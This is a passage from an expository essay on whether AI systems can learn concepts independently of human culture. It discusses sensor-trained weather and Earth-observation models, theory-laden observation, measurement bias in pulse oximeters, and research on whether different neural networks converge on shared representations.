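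Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in fifteen steps, which connect the primes with the established subjects of elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very large number but cannot themselves be large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Number theorists have long used this kind of conflict between divisibility and size. On this account, the proof combines existing human ideas in a new way.

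Experts' first impressions differed. Keating recognised the ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof, but at first glance he thought that this one used something "completely different". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, a comment repeated in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The New Indian Express' opinion column *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as comparing the work to strip-mining and saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. These comments, made in the first days or weeks after the announcement, show that the proof was hard to read, but not that its ideas would remain foreign once somebody explained them.

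An earlier result suggests that such explanations are possible. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried more than 600 approaches without success, but it made progress on a related problem, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. The key words of the resulting paper (Claude, 2026) include the explicit formula, pair correlation and Sylvester's law of inertia, all standard tools that mathematicians had named long before. Within weeks, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine had confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and gone further, as Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

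Machines also learned from each other's work, with people as intermediaries. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results, a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. A discovery by one company's model helped a mathematician and another company's model make a larger one six weeks later. Human culture builds on earlier discoveries in a similar way, but here Lean could also stop errors from being passed on.

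The proof is the best evidence so far from language models for the improvement premise, since it passed a strict outside check on a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. It supports the independence premise much less, because Claude had learned from human mathematics and Alpöge steered it. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof also cannot settle the dispute over pass@k, because nobody has separated how much rewards, human text, Alpöge's guidance and weeks of computation each contributed.

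It is also unclear whether human tradition had put the answer out of reach. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The proof takes a completely different approach from Alpöge and Claude's. If mathematicians confirm it, a conventionally trained person will have reached the same theorem independently.

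## Learning from sensors instead of human records

Even a language model rewarded for answers that a computer can check has usually learned from human text first. A model that learns from satellites, microphones or thermometers doesn't need human text. Text covers only what somebody noticed and thought worth recording, a limit that sensor measurements might avoid.

### What instruments add

Human eyes respond to wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, a tiny part of the range that instruments can detect. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can map a forest at night or through cloud. Infrared sensors can measure the temperature of cloud tops. Microphones pick up elephant calls too low for people to hear, and a mass spectrometer can identify odourless gases. People had no words for most of these signals before they built the instruments, so a language model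 can learn about them only from what scientists later wrote.

Instruments make errors too, but different instruments tend to make different ones. Suppose an instrument's reading is y = x + b + e, where x is the true value, b is a constant bias and e is a random error. Averaging 100 readings cuts the typical random error to a tenth of its size but leaves the bias unchanged. Subtracting the reading of a second instrument gives:

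y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub> = (b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>) + (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>)

If two instruments measure the same quantity and the difference between them persists over many readings, at least one is biased. An investigator can tell this without knowing the true value, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the other. A third instrument may then help to identify the faulty one, unless it shares the fault.

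GraphDOP, an experimental model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), learns from many instruments at once. In visible-light satellite pictures, sunlight glinting off the sea can be as bright as cloud. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning from nature* that GraphDOP predicted the bright stripes of glint but did not predict cloud there. Presumably it could tell glint from cloud because other instruments in its training data respond only to cloud.

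### Learning without labels

In self-supervised learning, a developer hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word in text that people wrote, so a model trained without labels can still be strongly influenced by humans.

To combine data from several instruments, developers usually give each one an encoder, a small network that converts its readings into a list of numbers. A shared network merges these lists into one representation of each place and time, and separate decoders predict from it what each instrument recorded. If cloud blocks a satellite camera's view of a field on Monday but radar gets through, the model has to infer from the radar echo whether the crop is still standing to predict Tuesday's photograph. Space in the representation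 is limited, so training favours facts that help predict several instruments' readings, such as the presence of a crop, over random noise that doesn't help predict any.

### AlphaEarth Foundations

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that combines data from different instruments in this way to map the Earth's land surface. The model learned from more than 3 billion observations covering about 1.1 percent of the land. They come from optical cameras, radar, a laser that measures vegetation height, and sources on elevation, climate and gravity.

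The model takes a series of dated images and summarises each ten-metre square over a chosen period, such as a year, in 64 bytes. Decoders must reproduce the measurements from that summary, given the date and the geometry of the sensor. A second network, the student, learns alongside the main one, and a third aligns the summaries with text about the same places. Another part of the training spreads the summaries apart, because a network trained only to make them agree could succeed by giving every place the same summary.

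Brown and colleagues tested the summaries on 15 mapping tasks, including identifying crops and detecting changes in land cover. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier or formula to a small number of labelled examples. Errors were on average 23.9 percent lower than those of the next-best method with up to 300 examples per category, 10.4 percent lower with ten, and about 4 percent lower with one.

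The most striking result was for evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, which photographs don't show. The model's summaries predicted it with an r<sup>2</sup> of 0.58, while no other method exceeded 0.2. This is good evidence that combined sensors can reveal something hard to perceive, though scientists had defined and estimated evapotranspiration long before this model.

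AlphaEarth does not satisfy the independence premise, because its training data also include a US land-cover map with human-defined categories, Wikipedia articles about particular places, and a physics-based reconstruction of past conditions on land. Adding these human-made sources to the satellite data helped, although each further group of sources tended to bring a smaller gain. The tests also used human categories, so the scores measure how well the model recovers distinctions that people already make. If its 64 bytes also encode a distinction that nobody has made, these tests would not detect it.

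### One temperature reading

People make several decisions between when an airport thermometer measures the temperature and when a model trains on the data, even though a thermometer seems much further from human culture than Wikipedia does.

People first decide what a sensor should measure. At an airport, for example, meteorologists want the temperature of shaded air about two metres above the ground. The ground itself may be much hotter on a sunny day, so a satellite that measures infrared radiation from the same airport records a different quantity.

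People also decide where to put the instruments. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training Google's newest weather model on data from roughly 5,000 stations located at airports because pilots need to know the weather there. The training data also came from about 15,000 stations in regional networks, which are mostly in Europe and North America. The Andes and the Himalayas have few stations of either kind.

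The thermometer measures electrical resistance. In a common type, a platinum wire has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0°C and 107.79 ohms at 20°C. Engineers use a standard formula to convert ohms to degrees on a temperature scale that governments agreed on in 1990, and they check the instrument against known temperatures. The airport usually reports the result to the nearest whole degree.

Someone also has to decide which readings to keep. For some kinds of observation, Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) discarded readings that differed greatly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They acknowledge in *GraphDOP* that this makes their dataset partly dependent on a physics model, and they expect to remove the check in a later version.

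Finally, developers may fill gaps between the stations. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in places with few thermometers, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. For each hour of training data, they added temperatures at 2,000 random locations, taken from ERA5 or from ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system. These invented stations used human theory to make up for the missing sensor data, and they greatly reduced the biases without making predictions worse at real stations that the model had not seen.

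These decisions differ in how much they threaten the independence premise. Calibration depends on human knowledge, but anyone can check a thermometer against melting ice, so it is hard to call calibration a cultural bias. Station locations are a better example of an inherited limit, because they reflect where people live, fly and spend money. Some weather records are human estimates. Lean and colleagues note that observers at manual stations estimate by eye how much of the sky is covered by cloud.

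### Does observation depend on theory?

Some philosophers have argued that no observation is free of theory. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. Tycho believed that the Sun circled the Earth, and Kepler believed the reverse. Hanson argued that in an important sense they would not see the same thing, because Tycho would see the Sun rise and Kepler would see the horizon turn away from it. Thomas Kuhn gave a historical example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Astronomers had recorded Uranus at least 17 times before 1781, but they took it for a star until William Herschel noticed that it moved.

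Critics accept that theory affects how people describe what they see, but deny that it determines the observations themselves. In a familiar illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Jerry Fodor pointed out in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking described small dense bodies in blood platelets that appear in the same places under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physics, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

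Beliefs influence a thermometer even less than they influence an eye. Some thermometers use the resistance of a platinum wire, which is the same whatever the forecaster expects. People need a theory to convert that resistance into a temperature, but that theory doesn't predict the weather, so the reading can still prove a forecast wrong. The danger arises when the theory being tested also determines which readings count.

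In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above the British research station at Halley in Antarctica had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors. NASA's scientists confirmed the loss when they re-examined the measurements. An expectation built into the software had delayed the discovery. GraphDOP's comparison with ERA5 carries a similar risk, because it could remove true readings along with false ones if the physics model were badly wrong.

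### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through a finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. Manufacturers use measurements from volunteers to convert this ratio to a percentage, but many of these studies included few people with dark skin. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin.

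*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), by Michael Sjoding and colleagues, compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92 to 96 percent at the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88 percent, in 88 of 749 cases among Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of 2,778 among White patients (3.6 percent). In a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. The researchers knew only the patients' recorded race, an imprecise guide to skin colour, so the study does not show how the error changes with pigmentation.

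More readings from the same device cannot remove this bias. If an oximeter reads three points too high for a patient, the average of 10,000 readings will also be about three points too high. Self-supervised learning would not help either, even with data from a million more patients. A model that learns to predict the next reading from earlier ones scores best by reproducing the bias, because the reading it has to predict is biased too.

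The blood test can reveal the error because it analyses the blood directly rather than through the skin. But someone had to take both measurements from the same patients at nearly the same time and compare the results by race. An AI that learned only from oximeters could inherit a human oversight even if its training data never mentioned race.

### Forecasts that learn from reanalysis

Weather forecasting is the best place to compare learning from human theory with learning from measurements, because every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Most AI forecasting models learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The best known is ERA5, whose system starts from a short forecast and adjusts it to fit the observations made over 12 hours. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation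 on Real Station Observations* (2026) reports that this takes so much computing that ECMWF's supercomputer can reconstruct only six to nine days of weather in a day.

A simplified version with one temperature shows how the physics model's errors can survive. The system corrects the forecast by a fraction K of its difference from the observation:

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

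K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

The variances estimate how large the errors usually are. If they are 1 for the forecast and 3 for the observation, K is 0.25. If the forecast is 12°C and the thermometer correctly reads 10°C, the estimate is 12 + 0.25 × (10 − 12) = 11.5°C, so three quarters of the error remains. Where there is no observation, nothing corrects the forecast. The full system also spreads information from one place to another, but according to the same source, systematic errors enter the reanalysis wherever observations constrain it only weakly.

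Models that learn from this imperfect record have still outperformed the physics-based systems used to produce it. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that a DeepMind model trained on reanalysis beat the most accurate operational system of its type on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's own model, which learns from ERA5 and the centre's routine analyses of current weather. That model entered regular service on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperforms the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) on most variables and at most forecast lengths.

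AIFS can outperform the IFS because a reanalysis includes observations of what the weather did next, so a model trained on it can correct mistakes that the physics model makes when it forecasts on its own. These models have therefore improved on the human theory they inherited, though that inheritance may limit how far they can go. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, point out that models of many designs have reached about the same skill after training on ERA5, which uses less than 5 percent of the available observations. The similar scores may partly reflect how unpredictable the weather is, though the researchers think better knowledge of its starting state could extend useful forecasts by four or five days.

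### Forecasts that learn from observations

Newer systems use observations more directly, to different degrees.

| System | What it learns from | What each forecast starts from |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast and AIFS | Reanalysis (AIFS also uses routine analyses) | An analysis made with a physics model |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analyses, satellite data, weather stations and storm records | An analysis and recent satellite images |
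| Aardvark Weather | Reanalysis first, then observations | Observations |
| GraphDOP | Observations | Observations |

*Aardvark weather* (Vaughan et al., 2024) presents Aardvark as the first system to turn raw observations into a forecast without any input from a physics model at prediction time. It works on a coarse grid of 1.41 degrees, or about 157 kilometres at the equator, and uses about a tenth of the observations available to operational centres, but it had lower errors than operational physics-based systems on several variables and forecast lengths. Alexe and colleagues note that Aardvark first trained on ERA5, so what it learned still depends on physics models even though it doesn't use one to make a forecast.

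GraphDOP is a stricter test. The 2024 version trained on observations from 2004 to 2021. It received everything the selected instruments had recorded over 12 hours and had to predict what they would record over the next 12. To forecast further ahead, it used its own predictions as the next input.

GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground had errors about 15 percent lower than those of the IFS. Its three- to five-day forecasts were still better in the tropics but worse in the northern hemisphere. GraphDOP had the advantage of observations about five hours more recent. Standard corrections can also reduce the IFS's errors at weather stations by 10 to 15 percent, but the comparison used uncorrected IFS forecasts. GraphDOP's early lead was therefore too small to show that it had captured anything the physics model lacked.

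Later results are stronger near the ground. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version on June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The newer version's typical error for two-metre temperature began at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS on the same grid, and stayed lower until the fourth day. It also predicted surface winds better than the IFS for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two systems were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS did better. GraphDOP made larger errors in winter, perhaps because its data lacked observations of snow.

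These scores compare GraphDOP with the IFS, which AIFS also beats on most measures. They show that a model can learn to forecast without being trained on a reanalysis, but not that it forecasts better than a model trained on one.

Researchers have since used the approach to reconstruct past weather. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS trained on observations, which reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. When checked against independent measurements, its high-altitude winds were about as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution. For some surface variables, its accuracy fell between that of ERA5 and that of ERA5's predecessor. It made hurricanes too weak, as expected with a grid of about 112 kilometres, and made some very dry parts of the atmosphere too humid.

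AIFS-DOP also reproduced the relation between wind and pressure that follows from the Earth's rotation, including how it changes with latitude, although nobody had programmed this relation into the model. This counts against a strong version of the divergence premise, because the model learned something meteorologists already knew. However, its developers were checking for known physics, so they might not have noticed an unfamiliar regularity.

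### What remains of the physics model

McNally, Lessig and colleagues wrote in *An update on AI-DOP* (2025) that ECMWF's new forecasts came "purely from observations alone". That description is fair if it means the model did not learn to copy a physics-based reconstruction, but people and physics models still shaped the observations.

GraphDOP's developers chose which instruments to include, used the ERA5 check on some readings, and applied corrections from ECMWF's physics-based system to some satellite data. In 2024 they left out atmospheric motion vectors, winds inferred from the movement of clouds and water vapour, because assigning a height to these winds usually requires a physics model. The version that Lean and colleagues studied a year later included them, although they wrote that it used "no prior knowledge".

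People also decided how much each kind of error mattered. GraphDOP's training reduces a weighted sum of squared errors, so tripling the weight on an error triples its contribution to the sum. Alexe and colleagues set these weights by hand. They later judged that the training had put too little emphasis on the lower atmosphere, where most weather occurs, because many of the satellite channels they used respond mainly to higher layers.

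GraphDOP's data still differs from a library of human opinions. Most of the choices behind it affect which parts of the atmosphere the model learns about and how accurately, and developers can change those choices and compare the forecasts. But the independence premise is true of such a model only in a limited sense, because the model inherits some of the gaps and corrections in human measurements, even though it doesn't inherit a complete human account of the weather.

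### Video and robots

Cameras are sensors too, and a model might learn about ordinary objects from video as GraphDOP learns about clouds from satellite data. *V-JEPA 2*, a video model from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. According to *World Models* (2026), it learned by predicting hidden regions of a video. It predicted a more abstract representation of these regions rather than every pixel, so it did not have to guess the position of every leaf on a moving tree, which is unpredictable and rarely matters.

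People filmed this video and chose to upload it. They pointed their cameras at things that interested them, usually from about eye level, and the cameras recorded the colours that human eyes can see. The video contains physical facts that nobody had to write down, such as how a cup falls, but it also reflects a great deal of human selection, so a model trained on it gets much more footage of kitchens than of deep-sea vents.

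Some of the tests also concerned human behaviour. V-JEPA 2 identified the movement in 77.3 percent of clips from a collection of people handling everyday objects. When predicting the next action in videos of people cooking, it scored 39.7 percent on a measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among five guesses.

A model cannot learn to control a robot from video alone, because video does not show which motor commands produce which movements. Meta's researchers therefore trained the model further on less than 62 hours of robot data, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The data included the robot's actions but no labels or rewards. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) draws a similar distinction between learning from observation and learning from active behaviour, and argues that an autonomous learner needs both.

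The resulting model could plan movements for robot arms in places it had not encountered. A person gave it pictures of the goals, such as an object in a new position. The model predicted the results of possible actions and chose those that should bring the scene closest to the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the arms could pick up and move objects without further training on the task or location. This is strong evidence that a model can gain practical knowledge from watching and needs only a little interaction to use it.

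This result is weak evidence that AI can learn independently of people. The robot data came from Droid, a collection in which human operators controlled the arms, so even those 62 hours recorded what people chose to do. People also supplied the goals.

An agent could gather all its own experience instead. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated agents at Harvard that learned without human data or rewards. Agents that found enough food and water reproduced, passing random changes in their neural networks to their offspring. Some agents had a compass or could see nearby squares, while others could sense only the square they were on. When food was far from water, the agents with better sensors reliably evolved long journeys between the two. They did so without being shown the route, although the researchers had chosen what they could sense.

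## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

AlphaZero learned the importance of king safety without seeing a human game, and a weather model trained on measurements reproduced a relation between wind and pressure that meteorologists already knew. Perhaps any good learner would have found these ideas, because the structure of chess and of the atmosphere makes them useful. If most of the world has this kind of structure, a machine that learns without human data will not form concepts foreign to people, and the divergence premise is wrong. Two theories predict that different learners will form the same concepts, one from research on neural networks and one from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

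### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as alike get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should form similar models of it.

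Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might become more alike. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one well, so networks trained on many tasks should resemble each other more. Larger networks can represent more rules, so they are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to learn simple rules, and this tendency may strengthen with size, so large networks should learn the same simple rules out of the many that fit the data.

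They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. If such a network learns perfectly, the similarity it gives to observations a and b is, apart from a constant:

log (P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose lightning and heavy rain each account for 10 percent of observations. By chance, they would make up 1 percent of nearby pairs. If they actually make up 4 percent, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. A network that learns from camera images and another that learns from microphone recordings would learn the same similarities, provided that every event has its own picture and its own sound.

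The proof does not apply if an instrument cannot tell two events apart. For example, two species of warbler may look identical but sing different songs, so a network with a camera would treat them as one species and a network with a microphone would treat them as two. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

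The hypothesis therefore predicts that a learner without human data will arrive at familiar concepts only if it is large, has many tasks, and gets much the same information about the world as people do. Huh and colleagues do not expect convergence from a system with one narrow task, since a shortcut may work better for that task than an accurate picture of reality.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away". To predict the orbit of Mars, for example, an astronomer needs the mass and position of Jupiter but not the arrangement of its clouds. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

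Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* states that when information passes along a very long chain, only the information that every link passes on perfectly survives in the limit. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer form such a chain, because heat from the toaster passes through them one by one and each layer is affected only by what the previous one passed on.

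Suppose each layer passes on a yes/no detail correctly with probability 0.9. After n layers, the chance that the detail is still correct is:

(1 + 0.8<sup>n</sup>) / 2

The chance of being correct is 55 percent after ten layers and 51 percent after twenty, hardly better than a coin toss. A quantity that each layer passes on exactly would still be correct after a thousand layers. The same can happen over time instead of distance. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but their number and total energy stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the gas an hour later therefore has to work with quantities like these, even if they have never been taught physics.

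A reply in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update* describes information at a distance as more a property of the universe than of the observer. If that is right, a machine trained without human data should still arrive at something like the concept of temperature, even if its design is very different from a brain's.

The theory has had much less experimental testing than the Platonic hypothesis, and its mathematics is disputed. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* calls the technical ideas unimpressive, and a commenter whose remarks were published with it admits to having underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. Those approximations matter because no learner deals with infinite distances.

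In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) asks whether natural abstractions depend on goals, using pressure as an example. Someone inflating a tyre needs to know the pressure of the air, while someone checking a room for carbon monoxide needs to know its composition. Both are real, lasting properties of the gas, so the theory of natural abstractions can accommodate both, but the learner's goal determines which one it learns. Two learners with different goals could therefore have few concepts in common, even if the same natural concepts are available to both.

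### Comparing nearest neighbours

Researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking which items each network places close together. They cannot compare the representations number by number, because the lists of numbers may differ in length and in what each position means. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one network, and a wolf, a cat and a sheep in the other. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for that photograph is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all the items.

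Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many matched. If the models were unrelated, an average of 10 in every 1,023 neighbours would match, a score of about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. This is about sixteen times the chance level, so the models clearly have something in common, but most of the neighbours did not match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap to a perfect score is noise or a real difference. Longer captions raised the agreement, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what short captions leave out.

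"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. This fits the paper's first proposed cause, that fewer representations work well as the number of tasks grows.

Neither comparison tests learning without human data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and some of the vision models had learned from human labels. The vision models trained on captions had representations most similar to those of the language models. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers often try to build systems that work as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

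A smaller experiment used less human language. The researchers measured how often pairs of colours appeared within a few pixels of each other in photographs, then placed colours that often appeared together close to each other. The arrangement roughly matched how people perceive the similarity of colours, as did one based on a language model's representations of colour words. The calculation from photographs didn't need colour names, but engineers design cameras to record the colours that people see, so the data already reflected human vision.

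### Disputes about the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. One measure they examined, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only close neighbours. When networks represent each item as a long list of numbers and only a few items are tested, CKA can be high even if the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks are also more likely to score high by chance, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 50 layers each have 2,500.

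To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions. They then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gave them a threshold that a score would exceed by chance only about 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A negative result counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a score of 0.16 would become 0.14 / 0.98, or about 0.14. The table shows the correlation between the language models' ability and each measure of their agreement with vision models.

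| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure.

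Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think it is too early to rule out the stronger claim. They think the CKA trend disappeared partly because of the correction itself, which can penalise a score based on the best match between layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction.

Researchers also dispute how the number of test items affects the results. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested much larger collections of pictures, and agreement on a fixed number of neighbours fell sharply. In its examples, the vision model and the language model each found a better match in the larger collection, but no longer the same one. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the scale of the comparison. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 are the closest 1 percent, whereas ten out of a million are the closest 0.001 percent,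 which requires much finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score stayed nearly stable in the cases they tested. The models therefore seem to share broad groupings, but agree much less about which of many similar items is the most similar.

Even perfect agreement between learners would not show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If part of a network responds to foxes and also to small orange dogs, it might represent foxes and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "foxes or small orange dogs" and always be right. Two networks with the same response would count as aligned either way, even if both were mistaking the dogs for foxes.

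*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks have similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that representations cannot converge to the world's events, because those events are not themselves a representation. This seems mainly a problem of wording, since the Platonic hypothesis would make the same predictions if it said that networks converge on the best available model of those events.

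### Molecules

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) later looked for convergence among 59 scientific models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. The models had learned from data on molecules, materials and proteins. Some received a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others received the positions of its atoms in space. Representations in these two kinds of model were more similar than those in vision and language models had been in the original study. The similarity between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was almost twice that of the best of these pairs.

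Models of materials also agreed more with the best model as they became better at predicting energies. The Platonic hypothesis predicts this, and it is harder to attribute to human culture than agreement between captions and photographs. But the models were not independent. Most of those that used atomic positions had trained on the same large dataset, and training data affected a model's representations more than its design did. Much of the data used to train such models comes from simulations, so the models also share the physics that people built into those simulations.

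On molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all the models' representations collapsed into one that contained little information. By global measures, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials, because they missed the same distinctions. High agreement between machines is therefore not evidence that they are right.

### Galaxies

Astronomy offers a test with data that people did not write or simulate. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) gave models images of the same galaxies from different telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, which detects infrared light. It also compared images with spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength, using Specformer, a network trained only on spectra.

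Models that agreed more across instruments also better predicted a galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance). This was true of agreement measured by shared neighbours, corrected for chance, but generally not of agreement measured by CKA. An image and a spectrum have almost nothing in common as raw data, so the agreement probably comes from the galaxies themselves.

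Most of the models had learned from ordinary photographs or text. Among the image models, only AstroPTv2 had trained on pictures of galaxies. It fitted the same trends as the others in both its predictions and its similarity to other models. This is one of the more relevant results for the divergence premise, because the model with the least exposure to everyday photographs did not develop unusual representations. But astronomers had chosen which parts of the sky to survey and how to process the images, and the researchers used the models to predict three properties that were all familiar to astronomers.

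Larger models agreed more in 60 of 96 comparisons, which is better than chance but far from consistent. The main exceptions came from DINOv3, a family whose smaller models are trained to copy a large one. The bigger these copies were, the more they generally agreed with the large model and the less they agreed with models outside the family. Copying can therefore make models more alike without bringing them closer to a representation that independent learners share.

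Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether shared neighbours mean shared concepts. They examined 36 models and found significant agreement on neighbours somewhere in the network in all 139 comparisons. They then fitted a simple formula to predict redshift from a model's representations of one survey's images, and applied it to the same model's representations of another's. Within a survey, the formula had an average r<sup>2</sup> of 0.50. Between surveys, it did worse than guessing the average redshift in all 31 cases. The median r<sup>2</sup> was −1.43, which means squared errors about 2.4 times those from guessing the average.

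Two maps of the same country show how this can happen. If one is upside down, every town still has the same neighbours, but a rule such as "towns further right are further east" works on only one of them. The failure shows that a high neighbour score is not enough for one representation to replace another in scientific work. It does not prove that the model represented redshift differently in any deep sense, since a suitable conversion might have fixed the problem. After allowing for differences in design, Duraphe and colleagues also found no tendency for larger models to agree more.

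### Image patterns that people do not see

The best-known evidence for non-human concepts comes from image classifiers. A change to a picture too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often contain real information, whereas many researchers had regarded the mistakes as a fault in the classifiers.

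They altered pictures in this way and gave each one the label that the classifier now chose, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures, and it did well when tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Only the invisible changes usefully linked the training pictures to their labels, so the changes in pictures labelled "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

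The experiment shows that a classifier can rely on patterns that people do not notice but that predict well. It is weaker evidence that a classifier can form concepts foreign to people, because people chose the categories, such as "cat", and told the network which pictures belonged in each.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as predicting hidden parts of a picture, and described them as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, which allows for shortcuts in systems with a narrow task. The patterns raise a classifier's score on ordinary pictures but also make it easy to fool, so they are a doubtful example of improvement.

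### Languages that agents invent

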